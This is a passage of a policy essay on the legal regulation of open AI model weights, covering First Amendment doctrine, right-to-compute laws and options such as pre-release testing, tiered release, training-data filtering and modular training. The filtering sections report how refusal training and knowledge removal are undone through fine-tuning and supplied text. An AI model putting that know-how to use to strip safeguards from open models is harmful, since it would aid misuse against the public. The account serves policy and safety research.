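Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon involve the First Amendment but not the status of weights. A government that retaliates against a developer for its opinions can violate the First Amendment even if weights are not speech. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed Judge Rita Lin's finding of retaliation, but the appeals court in Washington later rejected the retaliation claim in the parallel case.

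Another suit, filed on 1 September, concerns secrecy. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) collects the case papers, including a request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. If officials do apply unpublished rules to releases, developers can't know how to comply, which was part of the problem with the encryption licences.

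A challenger might also defeat a restriction without a speech argument, by showing that Congress never authorised it. Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system for AI would need a new law, because courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raises this problem. According to Harvard Law Review, the order required a licence for the models themselves, but the export category that would have covered weights was to come from the Biden administration's abandoned export rule.

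### How a limit on unprotected weights could still be a prior restraint

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they describe a licensing system for open releases as an "administrative prior restraint". The two positions are compatible.

Model weights are usually released with source code, documentation and research, which people write for other people to read. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, and that it protects text a person produces with a language model. If officials had to approve the whole release, or tested what the model wrote, their decisions could restrict protected speech even though the weights themselves were not speech.

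The other reason is uncertainty. Since a court might disagree with them about weights, they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection and design the law to survive. The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech, but only with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval for every film, partly because the process gave them no assurance of a prompt decision by a court. Drawing on that case and others, Mark and Scher list four requirements for an AI licensing system:

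1. The law sets clear standards for approving or refusing a release.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The developer can ask a court to review a refusal.
4. The government has to justify the refusal, so the developer doesn't have to prove a right to publish.

The law may not need these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, without regard to content. But a safety test that examines what a model writes about viruses could well count as regulating content.

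Mark and Scher favour government approval of advanced models, so their advice does not come from opponents of regulation. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. On its page for the study (Mark 2025, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), the institute describes the work as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

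In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Ben Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The law would then still stand if a court later ruled that weights are speech, and developers would have some protection from arbitrary decisions even if a court ruled that they aren't.

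Export controls, which American officials used in June, fit these requirements badly. The letter to Anthropic set out few standards, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, though people can still bring constitutional claims. If a court held that weights are speech, a similar Commerce Department letter stopping an American company from publishing them would probably not survive.

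### Three sample rules

Suppose Congress passed each of the following rules, so that nobody could object that an agency had acted without permission.

| Rule | If weights are not speech | Under intermediate scrutiny | Under strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing any model above a size limit | Would survive | Doubtful | Would probably fail |
| Required safety test before release | Would survive | Would probably survive if it had the safeguards | Might survive if limited to the gravest dangers |
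| Ban on government purchase | Would survive, unless it punished a supplier for its views | Same | Same |

A ban on publishing any model with more than a trillion parameters would cover K3 but not Inkling, the American open-weight model with 975 billion. Because a size limit doesn't depend on a model's content, a court that considered weights speech might well choose intermediate scrutiny, though Paradis argues for strict scrutiny even here. Preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons is clearly an important aim, but the rule is weakly connected to it because a small, specialised model may be just as dangerous as a large one, as Governor Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047.

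A developer could also argue that the government had passed over a narrower rule, such as a testing requirement. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not shown that it seriously tried measures that would restrict less speech. The government would answer that developers could still publish their research and offer the model as a service, and that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive rule. Its case would be stronger with evidence that models above the limit were more dangerous than the open models already available.

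Before SB 1047 was vetoed, Salib and his co-authors defended the bill's safety test, which would have required a developer to show that its model was reasonably safe from causing mass casualties or else take precautions. They argued that such a rule restricts weights because of what the model can do, not any message they express, and that it should pass intermediate scrutiny.

They thought the requirement would survive in court even if no developer could meet the standard for some time. A state may ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though this also stops protesters from burning effigies. But officials could not reject applications without reading them, or deliberately set an impossible standard to stop anyone from ever publishing. This distinction matters for open weights because users can remove a model's refusals. A developer might pass only by showing that the model lacks the dangerous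 ability altogether, so even a test set in good faith could block many releases.

Under strict scrutiny, the test would have to be much narrower. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. By analogy, a test limited to whether a model helps with biological weapons could survive without proof of an imminent attack. A test for general "harmfulness" would be far more vulnerable, and a test of political opinions would almost certainly fail.

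Whether weights are speech hardly matters for a ban on government purchases, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys and a developer that loses a federal contract can still publish its weights. Such a ban becomes a First Amendment problem when officials use it to punish a supplier for its opinions, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. The orders against DeepSeek are easier to defend because their stated reasons concern security and because a foreign company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights.

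Extending that ban to the public would be harder to defend, because Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people notify the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. If weights are speech, an American could challenge a ban on downloading K3 even though Moonshot could not. The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American business. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and relied on China's possible access to data about 170 million American users. That reasoning could support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but not on weights that run on an American's own computer.

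### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want to protect computing directly, without waiting for courts to decide what counts as speech. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a Right to Compute Act. Under the act, any state or local restriction on people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

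The test in Montana's act is essentially strict scrutiny. The act's definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover a laptop, a copy of Qwen3 4B and a data centre. If the state banned models above a size limit, somebody who wanted to run one could demand a compelling reason without proving that weights are speech. It is less clear whether the act protects publishing a model, as opposed to owning or using one.

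The act's examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances that data centres cause. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have a risk management policy.

The protection in Montana's act has large gaps. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, so the act would be no defence against a ban passed by Congress or a lawful export order. It doesn't limit private companies, which can still withdraw a service or lock a device. And because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it or make an exception. For now it mainly restrains state agencies and local governments, which were not the ones that restricted Fable 5 or threatened Moonshot.

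The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version for other states to copy. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025. New Hampshire's proposal that year was a constitutional amendment, which would also bind future legislatures. It needs approval from three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025.

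Critics object that such laws mainly protect the owners of data centres. A company with thousands of chips has much more to gain from a right to use "computational resources" than someone with a laptop, and it can afford to sue. A town that wanted to limit a data centre's demand for electricity or water might have to show a compelling interest. The nuisance exception would help with problems such as noise, but perhaps not with higher electricity bills. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's act, had already sponsored a 2023 law that protects cryptocurrency miners from special local restrictions and electricity rates.

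The law's text doesn't favour large owners, and it would protect an individual if Montana tried to control what people run at home. But American states have shown little interest in doing that, while many local governments have tried to limit data centres. The critics are therefore probably right that large owners will use these laws most in the near future.

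## Can misuse be reduced with less central control?

Misuse can probably be reduced with less central control, though no single measure works against every kind. Governments and developers have at least five options between banning open weights and leaving them unrestricted. None requires officials to watch what ordinary people run on their computers. Of these options, required testing gives the state the most power, because officials could use it to stop a developer from publishing.

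| Option | How it works | Evidence so far | Power it gives the state | Monitoring of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing | Evaluators test the most capable models, and the government can block one that fails | Agencies can measure some dangerous skills, but nobody has shown that compulsory tests prevent attacks | Considerable | None |
| Tiered release | Riskier models go only to approved users, or to them first | Medical databases work this way, but an early Llama model leaked | Little if voluntary, more if required | Checks on applicants |
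| Leaving knowledge out | Developers filter the training data or isolate risky knowledge | Promising experiments on small models | Little | None |
| Punishing conduct | Police and courts pursue people who cause harm | Long experience with fraud and hacking, with many culprits never caught | Mostly existing powers | Suspects |
| Stronger defences | Companies and public bodies make attacks harder and recovery faster | Good for some threats, slow for others | Spending, and duties on some industries | Checks on some customers, such as buyers of DNA |

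### Testing before release

In the July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Evaluators would look for cyber and biological risks and for signs that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared leading AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

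In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause in AI development but made testing and auditing one of five principles for a federal law. Government agencies or licensed private evaluators would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Officials could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. This goes further than the July proposal because a government could intervene before a model existed. Some critics still find it too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

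Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed plan, its *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. It has no special rule for open weights. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial limits protect small developers, but they would also let a startup publish a very capable model without any outside test. A final training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million at Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for an H100. Amodei's July wording would cover the startup because it depends on what the model can do, but somebody would have to measure the model's capabilities first.

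### Who sets the pass mark?

Anthropic's framework sets no numerical threshold and would let an agency act if the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards working. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices in the autumn is more specific. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused damage on that scale.

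These numbers describe a disaster, but an evaluator would still have to decide which test results make one likely. The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how difficult that is. AI models with impressive scores on biology tests made no significant difference to how many people finished the central tasks. The pass mark would therefore depend largely on the evaluators' judgment.

The draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. A developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its framework and suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let private evaluators take over only gradually and with government approval. It also insists that the government keep the authority to act when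 they fail. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator could not block a release under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a duty to test would change much, since the major companies already test their models. He wants to know what would happen after a bad result. Mishcon de Reya supports thresholds based on capability but doesn't think AI companies should set them alone. But the companies' influence may be hard to avoid. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's review of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

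### When an open model fails

If a closed model fails an evaluation, its developer can add filters and submit it again. An evaluator would have to test an open model without filters or refusals, since users can run it without either. The same model could therefore pass if offered as a paid service but fail if released for download. Its developer could then sell access instead, remove the dangerous knowledge, or wait until defences had improved. A university that couldn't run a public service might have to shelve its model.

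Some of the proposed powers would work poorly for open weights. In extreme cases, Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict a model already in use, but nobody could restrict downloaded copies. The word "imminent" in the draft bill is also a problem, because a judge might see no imminent danger on the day an open model is uploaded, even though someone might use it in an attack two years later, when no order could stop it. A law meant to cover open weights would have to let the judge consider that publication is permanent.

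### Would foreign developers comply?

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because an engineered disease would threaten China too. In November he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a shared test that could block a release.

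Without an agreement, governments can still test a foreign model if its developer sells access before publishing the weights, as British and American agencies did with Kimi K3. Those agencies could warn people about K3's hacking ability but could not stop the weights from being published. MacCarthy suggests that the United States could demand a test in return for access to its market. That might persuade a company that wants American customers, but it would not persuade one that was content to release its weights for free from Beijing.

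Chinese developers sometimes take precautions without an American rule, as Moonshot did when it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training material. But if only American developers had to pass a test, the test would mainly delay American open models, and people could download Chinese ones in the meantime.

### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a model's release depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would not release the model.

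Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these institutes have different priorities, and that formal international standards take too long to keep up with AI. Developers would have to pay for vetting, monitoring and secure computers.

Medical research already uses restricted access. UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic information, give sensitive records only to approved researchers. Such systems can work for years, but AI weights may be harder to protect because a single leak makes the model available to everyone. Meta tried restricted access in February 2023, when it offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online.

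The risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each approved laboratory has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 laboratories and over 99% with 500. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but their users depend on whoever runs the sandbox, much as the customers of a closed model depend on its provider.

A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, from smallest to largest, while it watched for misuse. Z.ai also staggered the release of GLM-5.3. The delay gives defenders a head start, and the weights eventually reach everyone.

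Voluntary tiers give the state no new power. If the law required them, somebody would have to decide who counted as a legitimate researcher, and could wrongly leave people out, which is also a risk in Anthropic's programmes for approved defenders. Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They think withholding such models may be the safest course, but it would also concentrate access, as opponents of restriction fear.

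### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, its developer could publish it without deciding whom to trust. Removing that knowledge after training is much harder. Refusal training and similar methods tend to hide this knowledge rather than erase it, and attackers have usually undone them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights.

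In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data works better. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the text and the others on filtered versions. The filter first searched each document for terms linked to dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small AI classifier, which either kept or removed them. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

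The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which a model couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

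O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on these subjects. The models still substantially resisted learning it. The University of Oxford (2025), where some of the researchers work, describes this as training on up to 25,000 papers and says the method is over ten times more effective than earlier ones.

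However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, and the researchers admit that an attacker who got that far could easily continue for a few thousand more steps. They expect the shortage of good training data to be a greater obstacle. The questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, even though they covered only fairly harmless material. That expense would not deter a government, though it might stop a lone amateur.

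Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, made it harder to get answers this way. But none of the safeguards the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without AI. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if a capable model can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

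K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, which couldn't hold a conversation or use tools. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak test of whether a model can give practical help in a laboratory. The method seems better suited to biology than to hacking. Facts about dangerous viruses appear in a small share of documents, whereas breaking into a computer uses the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful. This may be one reason K3.1 Pro lost so little of its cyber skill.

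### Modular training

A filtered model is also less useful to people who need the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on a way to serve both these people and other users with one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

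GRAM adds compartments to a neural network, one for each kind of risky knowledge. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, only the virology compartment learns from it. The developer can later remove that compartment and leave the rest of the model intact. Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Because each of these four compartments can be kept or removed, a single training run could yield up to 16 different models.

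In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a compartment had nearly the same effect as filtering out the relevant data before training. The lost ability was also harder to restore through fine-tuning than it was after using methods that try to erase knowledge from a trained model. As the models grew, the gap on the removed subjects widened, while performance on other subjects stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. This trend is encouraging because the method must work on larger models to be of much use.

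A developer could publish the main model and offer the virology compartment only to approved laboratories. Most users could then run and modify the main model freely, but the developer or a regulator would still control the compartment, and somebody could leak it. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its products, and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model tested was also less than one five-hundredth the size of K3. The title of a LessWrong post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises further doubt about whether GRAM would still work if a future model could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

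Neither method needs much state power. A regulator could leave developers to choose how to make a model safe and test only the result.

### Punishing conduct

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, wants governments to regulate "conduct, not code" by prosecuting fraud and the theft of trade secrets, deciding which models their own agencies buy, and agreeing with allies on security standards. He compares proposals to ban Chinese open models with past alarm over encryption and Bitcoin, neither of which the United States banned outright.

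Many complaints about open models concern acts that the law can address without restricting the weights. Stout cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could close those accounts and tighten its checks, and prosecutors could pursue the fraud. Stout adds that the main American law on economic sanctions exempts informational materials. A sanctions order against a free model file might therefore fail in court, while one against payments or services would have a better chance.

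The Take It Down Act of 2025 applies this approach to sexual images. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies whether the culprit used an open model, a closed one or Photoshop. But websites may also remove lawful images to avoid penalties, so even a law about conduct can restrict speech.

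Punishment does little against people the police cannot find or arrest, such as Russian military hackers. It also comes after the harm, which matters most when one attack could kill thousands.

Victims might instead sue the developer. Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases an open model that later enables a large attack. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety rule. Lawsuits leave the decision to courts instead of a regulator. But a university that feared an enormous claim might stop publishing models, while a foreign company with no American assets could ignore a judgment. Strict liability for everything users do could come close to a ban for developers against whom courts can enforce a judgment.

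### Strengthening society's defences

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society more resilient. They oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, including bans on open weights. They argue that such policies need increasingly harsh enforcement as training gets cheaper. The policies also reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of those products. A defence that relies on keeping models secret also fails if somebody steals the weights. They would rather protect the places where harm happens, for example by improving email filters.

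In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take the prospect of rapid progress seriously but still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the clearest examples of reducing misuse with less central control. Companies make DNA to order, and a person trying to build a virus might need to buy some. Anthropic's framework would require these companies to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customers who want them. Makers of machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory would have to do the same. Özcan and colleagues also recommend stricter screening. The rule would apply whether the customer's instructions came from K3, Claude or a textbook, and it would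 require information about buyers of DNA instead of everyone who uses AI.

Screening of DNA orders can fail. In an exercise described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Defenders can therefore improve the checks, but the checks help only if companies use them, and an attacker may need only one careless supplier.

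The framework's other measures include stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner indoor air, and early detection of new diseases. Anthropic also wants the government to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, and to send engineers to water utilities and regional hospitals. Most of this requires money more than new powers. But the framework also calls for more intelligence work on people seeking biological weapons and encourages AI companies to keep user data for a short time, and both of those measures need limits too.

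Defences may come too late, especially against a new disease. According to the framework itself, the most important ones take years to build and cannot be created in a crisis. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and his co-authors expect, they will also be slow to protect themselves, and a small group of attackers can act before they do.

This is a good reason to test the most capable models for biological risks while the defences are being built, but not to restrict every open model. Mishcon de Reya thinks closed weights may delay the spread of dangerous abilities but won't prevent it. In that case, the delay is worthwhile only if governments and companies use it to strengthen their defences.

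### Limits on the regulator

A government that can block a dangerous model can also abuse that power. The law can reduce this risk by allowing blocks only for listed harms. Anthropic's framework lists four: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI, and automated research that makes any of these worse. An official could not use these categories to block a model for its political answers. The framework would also require an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. As computing gets cheaper, thresholds can come to cover ordinary users, so Congress could let the agency exempt more developers but require a new law to cover more.

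Court review matters most when a developer cannot risk defying the government. One option in the framework is to make the agency sue before restricting a model. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. For open weights, such an order would have to come before the upload, and a short deadline would stop officials from blocking a release by delaying. Under the draft bill, only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one. Under such a law, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have withdrawn Fable 5 by letter.

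One drawback of the draft is that it would override some state laws on AI safety. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that its federal standard is too weak to justify this. A company that writes the rules for its own regulator may also take more care to limit the regulator's power than to make it effective.

Requiring officials to publish their reasons and the evaluator's findings, without dangerous details, would let outsiders check whether officials were using the power for its stated purpose. The requirement would have immediately revealed how Lutnick's June letter differed from the administration's public explanation. It would also help a judge compare the blocked model with others already available.

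Expiry dates can apply both to the law and to each order made under it. A law with an expiry date needs a new vote to continue, but legislators can keep renewing it. In 2001, Congress passed the section of the Patriot Act that officials later used to collect Americans' phone records, and it extended that section repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020. An expiry date is more useful on an order against a single open model. If equally capable models became available elsewhere six months later, the order would no longer prevent much harm, and the government should have to show a court why it was still needed.
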